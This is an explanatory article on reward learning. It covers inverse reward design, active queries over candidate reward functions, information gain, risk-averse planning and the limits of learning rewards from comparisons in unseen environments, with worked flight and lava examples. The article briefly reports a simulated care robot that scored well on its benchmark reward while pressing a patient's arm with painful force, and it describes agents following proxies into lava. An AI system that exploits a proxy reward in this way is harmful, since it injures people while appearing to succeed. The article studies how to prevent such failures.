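# Eliciting a human's intended reward through comparison queries when not all environments can be foreseen

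## The problem: a reward that must work in environments nobody listed

Reinforcement learning is a method for building agents, which are programs that choose a series of actions, such as a robot's controller. The designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation the agent can encounter, and the agent searches for behaviour that makes the total as large as possible. The rule therefore has to capture everything the designer wants. Even people who know what they want are often bad at writing it down as numbers, so researchers in a branch of the field called reward learning try to infer the rule from what people do or choose.

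An agent's problem consists of a reward function and an environment. The environment comprises the states the agent can be in, the actions it can take and the effects of those actions. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) represents the environment as a decision process without a reward function. This separation matters because a designer can use the same reward function in many environments, and it will produce different behaviour in each. An agent's trajectory is the sequence of states and actions it passes through.

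Most work on this subject defines reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measured properties of a situation. Each feature's weight sets how much it counts. *Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) uses a typical toy case, a robot on a 12-by-12 grid, where each cell has its own feature values and therefore its own reward. The reward of a whole trajectory $\xi$ is $w\cdot\phi(\xi)$, where $w$ lists the weights and $\phi(\xi)$ lists how much of each feature the robot collected along the way.

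### Tuning until it looks right

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with an agent that buys flights. Its user, Alice, likes cheap flights but would pay 5 dollars to avoid a layover and 3 dollars to avoid a red-eye, a flight with an overnight leg. Her intended reward, the one that would rank behaviour as she wants in every environment, therefore has weights of −1 per dollar, −5 per stop and −3 for an overnight leg. She cannot readily state these weights, so she adjusts the reward until the agent chooses well. She starts with −1 per dollar, and the agent picks a 6-dollar flight with a layover. She adds −5 per stop, and it picks the 7-dollar nonstop. She believes she has finished, but the weight on overnight legs is still zero. The agent had never wrongly picked a red-eye from the list she was using, so she could not have noticed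 the omission. On the next list, it buys a red-eye because it is slightly cheaper.

Alice wrote a proxy reward, which is a reward function that someone writes or picks because it gives good behaviour in the environments they looked at. She arrived at it in the usual way, by trial and error. Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners for *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% had designed their most recent reward function this way. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports the same of all eight driving publications whose authors described their process. Language models now often run the loop, as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes. The model writes candidate reward functions, a training run produces an agent for each, and the model revises the best candidate. This saves labour, but the feedback still comes from the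 environments in the loop. Even in those environments, an agent can score well and behave badly. One simulated care robot, trained to scratch a patient's itch, did well on the benchmark's reward but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain.

Booth and colleagues also measured how well hand-written rewards carry over from one environment to another. They asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to write a reward function for a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent was supposed to spend as many steps as possible not hungry, and it could eat only when it was not thirsty. Participants set four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and their reward was supposed to work wherever the food and water lay. With food and water in adjacent corners, 83% of the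 submitted rewards led to the right behaviour, compared with 47% when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 per step for being hungry but not thirsty. That works when food and water are close together, but when they are far apart, the best policy under this reward is to stay hungry and keep collecting the 0.5. This is a single toy task, but it shows that a reward can fail when only the distance between familiar objects changes.

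This happens because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) defines, for a given environment and desired trajectory, the set of all weights under which that trajectory is optimal. A designer stops tuning on finding any weights in this set. Another environment has a different set, which may not contain those weights, so a change that repairs behaviour in one environment often breaks it in another. Checking the weights in five environments shows that they lie in the overlap of five sets, but not that they will work in a sixth environment, unless it resembles the others in the respects that matter. Researchers call the difference between the environments used for design and those met later distribution shift. Learning the reward from people does not remove this problem. *GIFT* (2026), a paper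 on robots that must adapt their rewards after training, notes that the standard methods assume training and test trajectories come from the same distribution, and that a learned reward may give unreliable values for objects its training did not cover.

### Lava

The best-known illustration is in *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017). An engineer, Alice, wants a robot, Rob, to drive to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she sets reward weights for those. In one version of the experiment, the target is worth +1, dirt +0.1 and grass −0.2. Rob behaves well on her maps, but then encounters lava. If lava has its own feature, Alice never gave it a considered weight, and if that weight is zero, Rob will drive across the lava whenever that route is shorter. If Rob's perception system has no category for lava, it classifies the cell as something else, and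 the reward is arbitrary.

Alice's weights were good for the maps she had. The harm comes from treating them as a complete statement of what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the agent treat them as evidence instead. Alice chose the weights while looking at these maps, presumably because they made Rob behave well there, so an agent that knows the maps can work out how much it can infer from her choice.

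To do this the agent needs a model of how people choose proxies:

$$P(\tilde w \mid w, M) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta \; w\cdot\tilde\phi\big)$$

Here $\tilde w$ is the proxy Alice chose, $w$ is one guess at her intended weights, and $M$ is the training environment. The term $\tilde\phi$ lists how much of each feature the agent can expect to collect when it pursues $\tilde w$ in $M$. If the guess $w$ is right, $w\cdot\tilde\phi$ is the intended reward the agent can expect to earn by doing so. The sign $\propto$ means "proportional to", so the probability is the expression on the right divided by its sum over all the proxies Alice could have chosen.

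The remaining symbol, $\beta$, is the rationality parameter, which sets how reliably the modelled person picks the better option. Suppose Alice chooses between two proxies, and the behaviour from one earns 1 more unit of intended reward than the behaviour from the other. She picks at random if $\beta = 0$, picks the better one 73% of the time if $\beta = 1$, and does so about 95% of the time if $\beta = 3$. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) derives the same exponential form from the assumption that a person settles for options that are good enough on average, with a lower standard giving a lower $\beta$. As $\beta$ grows without limit, each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is at least as good as the rest.

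This formula depends on the weights Alice typed in only through the behaviour they cause in $M$, so two proxies that send Rob along the same route on her maps are equally probable choices.

Bayes' rule turns the model round, from "how likely is this choice, given what she wants" to "how likely is it that she wants this, given her choice":

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, M) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(\beta \; w\cdot\tilde\phi)}{Z(w)}\;P(w)$$

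$P(w)$ is the prior, the probability the agent gave to $w$ before seeing Alice's choice. The result is the posterior. $Z(w)$ is the sum over every proxy she could have picked. It prevents a guess $w$ from gaining probability just by assigning high reward to every route, since that would have made all her options look good. It also takes the most computation, because each term requires working out how the agent would behave under another proxy. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either with a random sample of proxies or by treating the proxy's route as if Alice had demonstrated it $\beta$ times.

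### What the posterior contains about lava

Alice's maps have no lava, so Rob collects zero lava on them under every proxy. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in $w\cdot\tilde\phi$ and drops out of both the numerator and each term of $Z(w)$. This makes the probability of Alice's choice the same whether she hates lava, loves it or has no opinion. If the prior treated the lava weight as independent of the other weights, Bayes' rule leaves its probabilities unchanged. For example, an agent that began by giving −10, 0 and +10 a third each ends with a third each. This would still be true if Alice were more careful or $\beta$ were higher.

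That ignorance is useful only if the planner takes account of it. An agent that maximises expected reward in effect plans with the average of the weights, and in this example the average lava weight is zero. If the route across one lava cell saves 2 units of travel, its expected reward is 2 higher than the detour's, so Rob drives into the lava, as he would have under the proxy.

Risk-averse planning means choosing actions that score acceptably under all the rewards still thought possible. In the version Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use, the agent draws a sample of weights $w_i$ from the posterior, scores each trajectory by the lowest reward it gets under any of them, and takes the trajectory whose lowest score is highest:

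$$\xi^* = \arg\max_{\xi}\,\min_{i}\; w_i\cdot\phi(\xi)$$

With the weight of −10, the lava route scores 8 lower than the detour, so Rob takes the detour. A gentler rule, which Liampas also tries, subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that has learned from demonstrations but is still unsure about one tile. Crossing the tile has an expected value of 8.0, compared with 5.2 for avoiding it. After the planner subtracts two standard deviations, crossing is worth 2.7, so the agent takes the longer route.

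Rewards are meaningful only relative to one another, so the worst-case rule needs a reference point, and a poorly chosen one distorts the result. If the designer happens to measure features so that some action has the value zero on all of them, that action scores zero under every possible weight, and the planner will pick it unless another action scores above zero under every weight. Of the reference points Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared, the average features of the training environment worked best. With that choice, an uncertain agent falls back on routes that resemble the ones its designer saw.

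The experiments used training maps of dirt and grass, and test maps on which 5% of the cells were lava. Agents that combined the posterior with risk-averse planning drove into lava on substantially fewer runs than agents that treated the proxy as the true reward. This held even when the agent had no lava feature and saw each cell only as 50 numerical readings. All the methods did worse when the reward was calculated from a classifier's labels of dirt, grass or target, because the classifier labelled some lava as target. A program supplied the proxies, so these results show that the inference works when the model of the designer is roughly right. They don't show whether real designers choose proxies as the formula assumes. The method also requires something close to the intended reward to be among the candidates, which fails if, say, the features are raw colour values and no weighting of them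 picks out lava.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that this caution has a drawback, since an agent that avoids whatever its designer never considered will avoid a pot of gold as readily as lava. They expected the remedy would be to ask the designer more questions.

### Two kinds of question

In a trajectory query, the person compares two or more examples of behaviour, called trajectories, and picks the best. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, and let them prefer one, call them equal or decline to compare. In a reward-function query, the person instead picks which of several candidate reward functions leads to the best behaviour in a given environment. Mindermann and colleagues built their method on reward-function queries, which the agent selects by how much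 it expects to learn from the answer.

Jeon and colleagues show that one formula covers both trajectory queries and reward-function queries. The person picks from a set of options, each option stands for some behaviour, and the probability of a pick rises exponentially with the intended reward of that behaviour. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026), for instance, still uses this model. In a trajectory query, each option is itself the behaviour. The trajectory need not come from a working environment. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, for example, ask about imagined trajectories, which are lists of feature totals, and many of them may be physically impossible. In a reward-function query, each option is a set of weights, which produce behaviour only in an environment.

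The same reward-function query can have different correct answers in different environments. Suppose Alice's true penalty is 1 for each cell of grass Rob crosses and 0.1 for each extra step. The query offers her two reward functions that both penalise steps by 0.1 but penalise grass by 0.2 and 2. On a map where avoiding one cell of grass takes 5 extra steps, Rob crosses the grass under the first function and goes round it under the second. Alice picks the second, because the detour's penalty is only 0.5. On a map where the detour takes 15 steps, the two functions still lead to different routes, but she picks the first because the detour's penalty is now 1.5. If she answers without error, Rob can infer from the first map that her penalty for grass is more than 0.5 and from the second that it is less than 1.5. On a map with no grass, both functions lead to the same route, so he learns nothing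 from her answer.

None of these maps contains lava, and Mindermann and colleagues concede that their queries cannot recover the weight of a feature that is absent from the environment they ask about. An agent may have a long record of honest answers and still have no information about the cell in front of it, or answers about two well-chosen maps may be enough for it to act correctly on a thousand others. The problem is to determine which actions in other environments are justified by a set of answers about some environments.

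## Asking a person to choose between candidate reward functions

Alice's final proxy gives the agent one piece of evidence about what she wants. Active Inverse Reward Design (Mindermann et al., 2018) replaces that choice with a series of smaller ones. In each round, Alice answers one reward-function query, and the agent updates its probabilities and chooses the next query. The argument for this is that small choices can reveal preferences that even a carefully tuned proxy does not.

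### One round

The agent uses two lists of reward functions. The longer one contains the possible intended rewards, up to a million in the experiments, and the agent initially gives them all the same probability. The shorter one, the pool, contains the proxies it can show to Alice. In the main experiments with this kind of question, the pool held 100 randomly drawn proxies.

A small pool of reward functions is enough because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so the agent can discard most proxies and still show the person most of the possible behaviours. The pool doesn't have to contain the intended reward, because the agent's probabilities cover the full list of candidates.

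Before the first question, the agent works out how it would behave in the training environment under each proxy in the pool and stores the resulting trajectories. Planning is the slow part of the method, so doing it in advance saves Alice from waiting between questions.

A round begins with a query $Q$, a small set of proxies from the pool. Alice looks at what the agent does under each of them and picks one, $a$. For every possible intended reward $w$, the agent multiplies its current probability by the chance that a person with those weights would have picked $a$:

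$$P(w \mid a, Q) \;\propto\; P(w)\;\frac{\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\phi_a)}{\sum_{b \in Q}\exp(\beta\, w\cdot\phi_b)}$$

Here $\phi_a$ is the expected amount of each feature the agent collects when it pursues proxy $a$. The choice model is the one from inverse reward design, except that the denominator sums over only the proxies in the query, whereas the one-shot method sums over every proxy Alice could have written.

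### Three flights

A simplified version of the flight example shows what the small sets achieve. Suppose the training environment is a list of three flights. The agent knows that each dollar lowers Alice's reward by 1 and each stop lowers it by 5, but it doesn't know whether she minds red-eyes. It gives a probability of one half to each of two hypotheses. Under H0 a red-eye doesn't affect her reward, and under H1 it lowers her reward by 3. The table shows the intended reward of each flight.

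| Flight | H0: red-eye costs 0 | H1: red-eye costs 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 dollars, nonstop, red-eye | −7 | −10 |
| 6 dollars, one stop, red-eye | −11 | −14 |
| 8 dollars, one stop, daytime | −13 | −13 |

Suppose the agent first offers three proxies, each leading to a different flight. With $\beta = 1$, Alice picks the proxy that buys the 7-dollar flight with probability 0.98 under H0 and 0.94 under H1. If she picks it, the agent's belief in H1 becomes 0.94 / (0.94 + 0.98), or 0.49. The agent learns almost nothing from this choice because the 7-dollar flight is the best by at least 3 units whether or not she minds red-eyes.

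Now suppose the agent offers only two proxies, both with a weight of zero on stops. The first also has a weight of zero on red-eyes, so it leads the agent to the cheapest flight, at 6 dollars. The second subtracts 3 for a red-eye and leads to the 8-dollar daytime flight. Alice picks the second with probability 0.73 under H1 and 0.12 under H0. If she picks the second, the belief in H1 rises to 0.86, and if she picks the first, it falls to 0.23.

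Alice would not want to use either proxy, since both ignore stops and she dislikes stops. This flaw makes the question useful, because an agent that ignores stops never buys the nonstop flight, so Alice has to compare the two flights whose order depends on her opinion of red-eyes. When she tunes a reward function by herself, she abandons proxies like these as soon as she sees what they do and never records which was worse.

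Alice's choice of the best option shows only that she prefers it to the others. When it wins easily, people with quite different preferences would all have chosen it, and only a comparison among the options they rejected can tell those people apart. If Alice never errs, asking her for the best of 100 proxies can produce at most 100 answers. Comparing the proxies in pairs can, in principle, rank all of them, and 100 items have about $10^{158}$ possible rankings. Weighted sums of 20 features could produce only a tiny fraction of those rankings, but still vastly more than 100.

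### Choosing the next question

The agent chooses the query with the highest information gain, which is the expected fall in its uncertainty about the intended reward:

$$IG(Q) \;=\; H[a \mid Q] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P(w)}\, H[a \mid Q, w]$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For answers with probabilities $p_i$, it equals $-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$ bits, so a certain answer has an entropy of 0 and a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1. The first term measures how unsure the agent is about Alice's answer. The second measures how unsure it would still be, on average, if it knew her intended reward. This remaining uncertainty comes from Alice's own unreliability, so resolving it wouldn't help the agent learn what she wants.

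For the three-proxy query above, the first term is 0.293 bits and the second is 0.275 bits, so the gain is 0.018 bits. For the two-proxy query, the terms are 0.984 and 0.684 bits, so the gain is 0.30 bits, about 17 times as much. The agent can calculate both gains before asking anything, so it would ask the two-proxy query.

The three-proxy query does have one very informative answer, since the belief in H1 would rise to 0.95 if Alice picked the 8-dollar flight from all three. But the agent gives that answer only about a 2% chance, and the formula weights it by that probability.

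The formula comes from *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, by Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011). The direct definition requires the learner to compute a new posterior for every possible answer to every question it is considering, which would be slow with a million possible rewards. They rearranged this definition to get the same number from entropies over the few possible answers, using only the current posterior. They also explain that a question scores well when each possible setting of the unknowns predicts a definite answer, but the predictions disagree.

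Without the second term, an agent can ask questions that nobody can answer. If two proxies lead to the same flight, Alice can only pick at random, so the first term is 1 bit. Her own uncertainty is also 1 bit, and subtracting it reduces the gain to zero. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) identified this fault in volume removal, a popular rival criterion that tries to rule out as many candidate rewards as possible. The paper proved that a query with identical options gets the highest possible volume removal score. In practice, a search for high scores often stops at a slightly better question, but its options can still be nearly the same. A robot learning how fast to move might ask whether its user prefers 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. In the paper's study with a real robot, people found the questions chosen by information gain easier to answer. However, information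 gain can only account for difficulty that the choice model predicts. If two long trajectories differ greatly in reward but are confusing to watch, the model treats the question as easy.

Finding the best query is itself a large search. A pool of 100 proxies contains about 75 million different sets of five, and the agent would have to calculate the gain for each. Mindermann and colleagues use a greedy search instead:

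1. Put one randomly chosen proxy in the query.
2. For each proxy in the pool, calculate the information gain of the query with that proxy added.
3. Add the proxy that gives the highest gain.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the query has the size wanted.

For a query of five proxies, this takes at most 500 calculations. The resulting queries worked as well as the best of 10,000 random ones. Liampas also builds queries one proxy at a time, but starts each new proxy with random weights and adjusts them step by step to raise the gain.

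The method is also greedy from one round to the next, because it looks for the best next question without planning later ones. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, with about three times as many questions, an agent that always asks the most informative next question gathers at least 95% of the information the best planned series would. The proof assumes a finite set of possible queries and calculations without sampling error. The paper also gives a stopping rule, which assigns each question a penalty, such as for the user's time, and ends the questioning when no question is informative enough to outweigh its penalty.

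The minimum number of queries depends on how many candidate rewards there are and how many options each query offers. Identifying one reward among a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits. An answer to a five-way query supplies at most 2.3 bits, so even a perfect respondent would have to answer at least nine queries, or 20 if each query offered only two options. An agent can often act well with less information, because it doesn't need to distinguish between rewards that lead to the same behaviour.

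### Letting the person set a few weights

Choosing between complete reward functions can be hard even when Alice can see the behaviour each one produces. If two proxies differ on many features, the agent may do some things better under one and some under the other, and Alice has to weigh these differences all at once. Mindermann and colleagues therefore designed a second kind of question, the feature query, in which the agent sets most of a reward function's weights and leaves a few for Alice to set. They imagine an interface with a slider for each free weight, so that she can watch the behaviour change as she moves it.

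The weights that Alice doesn't set still need values, because an agent can't choose how to behave with an incomplete reward function. Those values also determine which options the question compares. In the three-flight example, with a weight of −1 per dollar, Alice might set only the penalty for red-eyes. If stops have a weight of zero, the agent buys the 6-dollar flight when the penalty is below 2 and the 8-dollar flight when it is above 2. Alice's true penalty is 3, and she prefers the 8-dollar flight, so she moves the slider past 2. If she answers without error, the agent can infer that her true penalty is above 2.

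If stops have a weight of −5 instead, the agent buys the 7-dollar flight until the red-eye penalty reaches 6, then switches to the 8-dollar flight. Alice leaves the slider below 6, so the agent can infer that her red-eye penalty is less than 6. Both limits come from the same slider, but they differ because of the weight on stops, which she never adjusted. Every setting that leads to the same flight counts as the same answer.

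The agent therefore has to choose which weights to leave free and what values to give the rest. It picks the free weights greedily, as it picks the proxies in a discrete query (one that offers a fixed set of reward functions). It then tunes the other weights by gradient descent, making small adjustments that each raise the information gain. To calculate the gain, it treats each slider as having only a few positions: nine if there is one free weight, five each if there are two and three each if there are three. Alice could still set the weights as finely as she liked. Even at the settings that needed the most computation, choosing a query took a few seconds on one graphics processor, but planning for newly invented reward functions is still slower than looking up stored trajectories. Liampas left feature queries out for performance reasons.

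Limiting Alice to a few weights makes sense because people do badly with many. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026), 11 practitioners tried to set the eight weights of a simulated lunar lander's reward to match an expert's preferences between video clips. On average they adjusted the weights between 44 and 50 times. When participants had a running score of how well their weights agreed with the expert's preferences, agents trained on their final rewards touched down on the pad in 63% of attempts, compared with 20% when participants had no score. Participants could see the total reward their weights gave each clip, but they couldn't watch an agent trained on those weights, so the study shows how hard the task is without the display that a feature query provides. It also didn't test the case where most of the weights are already filled in.

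### Why not ask about trajectories directly?

Alice judges reward functions by looking at behaviour, so the agent could show her only the behaviour. In the flight example, it could ask the trajectory query "Would you rather have the 6-dollar flight or the 8-dollar one?", and her answer would move its belief in H1 to the same 0.86. Mindermann and colleagues concede that their method is generally overkill for problems with a single decision. Their reasons for preferring to ask about reward functions apply to longer tasks.

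One reason is that good questions are easier to find. A robot that can move in four directions for 20 steps has about a trillion possible sequences of moves, and most of them are aimless wandering. A reward function for the same robot might have 20 weights, and if designers have already chosen features that matter, a search over weights makes use of their work. Another reason is that each trajectory shown is the best way to pursue some goal, which should make it easier for Alice to understand than a random path. With feature queries, a few sliders can also cover hundreds of reward functions at once, while nobody could compare hundreds of trajectories. If the features are familiar, like price, Alice can set a weight without looking at any trajectories.

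The paper doesn't test these arguments with an experiment comparing reward-function queries with trajectory queries, though Mindermann and colleagues say they would like to run one. The last argument is the weakest, because people judge reward functions poorly when they work from the numbers. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025) had practitioners choose between finished reward functions. Their success rate was 41% higher when they also saw a score comparing each function with someone's preferences over behaviour.

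Reward-function queries also rule out some comparisons that trajectory queries allow, because the agent can show only behaviour that is optimal under one of its proxies. A flight that is middling in every respect may not be the best choice under any weights. If so, no reward-function query will include it, even if comparing it with another middling flight would give the agent the information it needs.

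Planning takes more computation as tasks grow. On a small grid, the agent can work out its behaviour under 100 proxies in advance, but in a realistic simulator each proxy may need a full training run. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) describes a system for a racing game that limits the number of these runs. A language model writes many reward functions, and the system keeps only the ones that agree best with preferences it has already collected. It trains an agent on each of these, and a model that can interpret video compares every pair of agents. This makes comparing reward functions practical, but the person comments only on the winning agent, after the model has made the comparisons.

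### Experiments with simulated answers

Mindermann and colleagues tested their method on two tasks. In the first, the agent buys one of 100 flights, each described by 20 random numbers. In the second, it moves around a 10-by-10 grid with random walls and 20 objects, some hot and some cold. The features are the distances to the objects, and the weights represent how hot or cold each object is. The agent should get close to the hot objects without passing too near the cold ones.

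In each experiment, the agent asked 20 queries about a single training environment. After every answer, the researchers measured how well the agent would do in 100 test environments, which had new flights or the same objects in new places. Their main measure was regret, which is how much intended reward the agent loses by acting on the reward it has learned instead of the intended one. The agent planned with the average of its posterior, without risk aversion.

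A program simulated Alice's answers using the same choice model that the agent used to interpret them, with $\beta = 0.5$ in both. The program made few errors that mattered. It picked the better of two options only 62% of the time when they differed by 1 unit, but more than 99% of the time when they differed by 10, and two random flights would typically differ by more than 20 because the weights ranged from −9 to 9. The agent also had an accurate description of the errors the program did make.

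The one-shot method has to consider every proxy, so the researchers cut the list to 10,000 possible rewards for this comparison. The simulated Alice picked the best of all 10,000 up to 20 times, and the researchers compared the results with those from random queries of 2, 10 and 50 proxies. On the first question, larger sets gave lower regret, because choosing the best of many options gives more information than choosing the better of two. After about five questions, small queries had lower regret than the one-shot method. By then the agent had mostly learned the best behaviour in the training environment, so asking for it again added little.

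The small queries were random, so this result can't be due to careful selection. In a separate test with the larger list of possible rewards and queries of five proxies, choosing queries by information gain did substantially better than choosing them at random. The advantage grew as the session went on. Early in a session, a random query is likely to address something the agent doesn't know, but later the remaining uncertainty is narrow and a random query usually misses it. In many cases the agent recovered the intended reward completely.

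For feature queries with one free weight, choosing which weight to leave free gave most of the benefit, and tuning the other weights improved the results further. Mindermann and colleagues also added up the regret after each of the 20 questions, a measure that favors early learning. Larger discrete queries did considerably better on this measure, but the comparison assumed that people judge many options as accurately as a few. They call this assumption unrealistic and suggest starting with large queries and moving to small ones.

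The test environments were new, but all 20 features appeared in every environment, so an agent that had learned the weights needed no other information. The results show that answers about one flight list carry over to other lists of the same kind, but they don't cover features that were absent from the list Alice saw.

### Confident beliefs about the wrong kind of reward

The experiment most relevant to how far to trust the result of such a procedure used a quadratic intended reward. This reward had weights for pairs of features, such as a flight being a red-eye and having a stop, as well as for each feature. Twenty features form 190 pairs, so a quadratic reward can express much richer preferences. The queries still offered only weighted sums of individual features. Feature queries worked well when the agent's list of possible intended rewards included quadratic ones. This is possible because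 the agent learns from the behaviour that Alice prefers, and the reward function that produced the behaviour can be simpler than the one she has in mind.

The researchers then had the agent wrongly assume that the intended reward was a simple weighted sum. The entropy of its posterior became low, which normally indicates that it has nearly finished learning, but its regret in the test environments was high.

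The flight example shows how this can happen. Suppose Alice minds a red-eye only if it has a stop, because she hates spending the night in an airport. The combination lowers her reward by 3, and a nonstop red-eye doesn't lower it at all. The agent considers only H0, under which a red-eye never lowers her reward, and H1, under which every red-eye lowers it by 3. When the agent asks her to choose between the 6-dollar and 8-dollar flights, which both have a stop, she answers exactly as she would under H1. If she gives the same answer to five such questions, the agent's belief in H1 rises to 0.9999. The agent then has to choose between two nonstop flights, a red-eye for 7 dollars and a daytime flight for 9. It picks the daytime flight, spending 2 dollars more to avoid a red-eye that Alice wouldn't have minded.

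Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among only the rewards on the list. Each answer shifts probability towards the rewards that fit it best, so the posterior can become narrow even if every reward on the list is wrong. A narrow posterior shows that the remaining candidates agree with each other, but they may all disagree with Alice.

This also removes the protection that risk-averse planning is supposed to give. Once H1 has a probability of 0.9999, a sample from the posterior will almost certainly contain only H1, so the risk-averse planner buys the same 9-dollar ticket as the ordinary one. The researchers could see the problem in the experiment because they knew the intended reward and could calculate regret. Someone using the method in practice couldn't do that, and would see only a reassuringly low entropy.

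Asking more questions does not solve the problem when none of the candidate reward functions can represent the person's preferences. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) simulated people comparing settings of an assistive robot, whose preferences were not weighted sums of the outcomes they cared about. A learner that assumed a weighted sum stopped improving while it still got more than 10% of comparisons wrong, even though it chose its questions actively. A learner that allowed curved relationships kept improving. Leaving out an outcome that mattered to the person sharply increased the errors, while including irrelevant ones did only modest harm. This favours including an outcome as a feature when its relevance is doubtful.

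Choosing questions by information gain can make matters worse, because the agent then relies on its assumptions twice, once to interpret the answers and once to decide what to ask. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, analyse this for the general problem of predicting a quantity. Let $f^*$ be the truth, $\bar f$ the best approximation that the learner's assumptions allow, and $\hat f$ what it has actually learned. The expected squared error over the cases it later meets is

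$$\mathbb{E}(\hat f - f^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}(\bar f - f^*)^2 + \mathbb{E}(\hat f - \bar f)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar f - f^*)(\hat f - \bar f)\big]$$

The first term on the right is the error built into the assumptions, and no set of answers can reduce it. The second is the error from learning from limited data. The third is positive when the two errors tend to point in the same direction and negative when they partly cancel. If the assumptions are right, $\bar f$ equals $f^*$ and only the second term remains.

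The choice of questions affects the second and third terms. Information gain doesn't measure whether the questions resemble the cases the learner will face, so a learner that chooses questions by it creates its own distribution shift. In the example above, the agent asked only about flights with stops and then had to choose between flights without them. Tang and colleagues propose a selection rule that also favours representative questions and ones likely to offset the built-in error. It did better than information gain alone in their tests.

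Park and Collins found a related weakness in choosing questions by information gain, even with a flexible model. With eight outcomes to weigh, bringing the error down to 10% took 958 comparisons with random questions, 563 with information gain, and 413 with a rule that favoured questions likely to settle many other close comparisons. As the number of outcomes grew, the third rule kept its advantage over random choice, but information gain's advantage shrank, and at the highest number they tried it needed more questions than random choice. They suggest that information gain selected questions from unusual regions where the remaining candidates disagreed only because no data constrained them. Their robot also had to learn how its settings affected each person, which made informative comparisons harder to produce.

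A wrong starting belief has a similar effect, because an agent that chooses questions by information gain asks little about anything it already considers settled. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this for robots that first learn from demonstrations and then ask trajectory queries. A person showing a robot how to carry coffee may keep the coffee well away from a laptop but pay little attention to how close it comes to people, and the robot may then become confident in a false conclusion about distance to people. The method detects which features the person handled inconsistently and erases the robot's conclusions about them. The robot, still choosing questions by information gain, then asks more about those features and tells the person which ones to concentrate on. In simulation, the corrected starting beliefs improved results by up to 30.8% when there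 were few questions, and in a user study both the corrected beliefs and this guidance helped.

The method still depends on a language model to correctly identify which features are irrelevant to the task. The weights of those features start close to zero. When the robot tells the person which features to concentrate on, it also assumes that no other feature influences the answer. If the language model wrongly labels a feature the person cares about as irrelevant, those answers cannot correct the mistake.

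## What comparisons in familiar environments leave undetermined

The agent paid 2 dollars too much to avoid a red-eye because its list of candidate rewards left out the one Alice intended. Suppose instead that the list contains her intended reward and that she answers as many questions as the agent asks, without mistakes. The agent can still fail to learn how to act in other environments, because two rewards can imply the same answers about this environment but different behavior in others.

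### Features that never vary

Suppose every flight on the list leaves in the daytime. Alice then gives the same answers whether a red-eye has no effect on her reward (H0) or lowers her reward by 3 (H1). The agent's belief in H1 therefore stays at one half no matter how many questions it asks, just as it could not learn the weight of lava from maps that had none.

A list of only red-eyes is no better, because H1 lowers the value of every flight on it by 3 and Alice's choices depend only on differences in value. The feature also has to vary separately from the others. Suppose the agent knows neither the penalty for stops nor the penalty for red-eyes, and every red-eye on the list has one stop while every daytime flight is nonstop. Alice's answers then depend only on the sum of the two penalties. Her real penalties of 5 and 3 produce the same answers as 8 and 0, or 1 and 7.

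When the reward is a weighted sum of features, Alice's choice between options $a$ and $b$ depends on $w\cdot(\phi_a-\phi_b)$. If a change $u$ in the weights satisfies $u\cdot(\phi_a-\phi_b)=0$ for every pair she could compare, the weights $w$ and $w+u$ lead to identical answers. With 20 features, the agent needs at least 20 pairs whose differences point in independent directions before every weight can affect some answer. So if the reward is a weighted sum of the given features, relatively few comparisons are enough in principle to cover all trajectories. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for comparisons in which people also state how strongly they prefer an option. In practice, the designer usually doesn't know whether the reward is such a sum, or which comparisons to choose.

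*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the general limit that comparisons identify differences in reward only over the range of options they cover. The posterior shows the uncertainty that remains, so a risk-averse planner can take account of it. If an agent had no feature for red-eyes, its posterior would not show its uncertainty about them.

### Rewards that agree here and part elsewhere

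Two rewards can also be indistinguishable even when the environment contains everything they disagree about. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2023) makes this precise by treating a source of data as a function $f$, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns all the data that a person with that reward would ever produce. If $f(R_1)=f(R_2)$, no amount of this data can distinguish $R_1$ from $R_2$. The possible rewards therefore fall into groups that produce the same data, and a learner can at best identify the group that contains the person's reward.

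Whether this matters depends on what the reward is for. Let $g$ be the function that takes a reward and returns the thing the designer needs, such as the best behaviour in some environment. The ambiguity is harmless if

$$f(R_1)=f(R_2)\;\Rightarrow\; g(R_1)=g(R_2)$$

for all pairs of rewards. Trouble arises when $f$ involves one environment and $g$ another.

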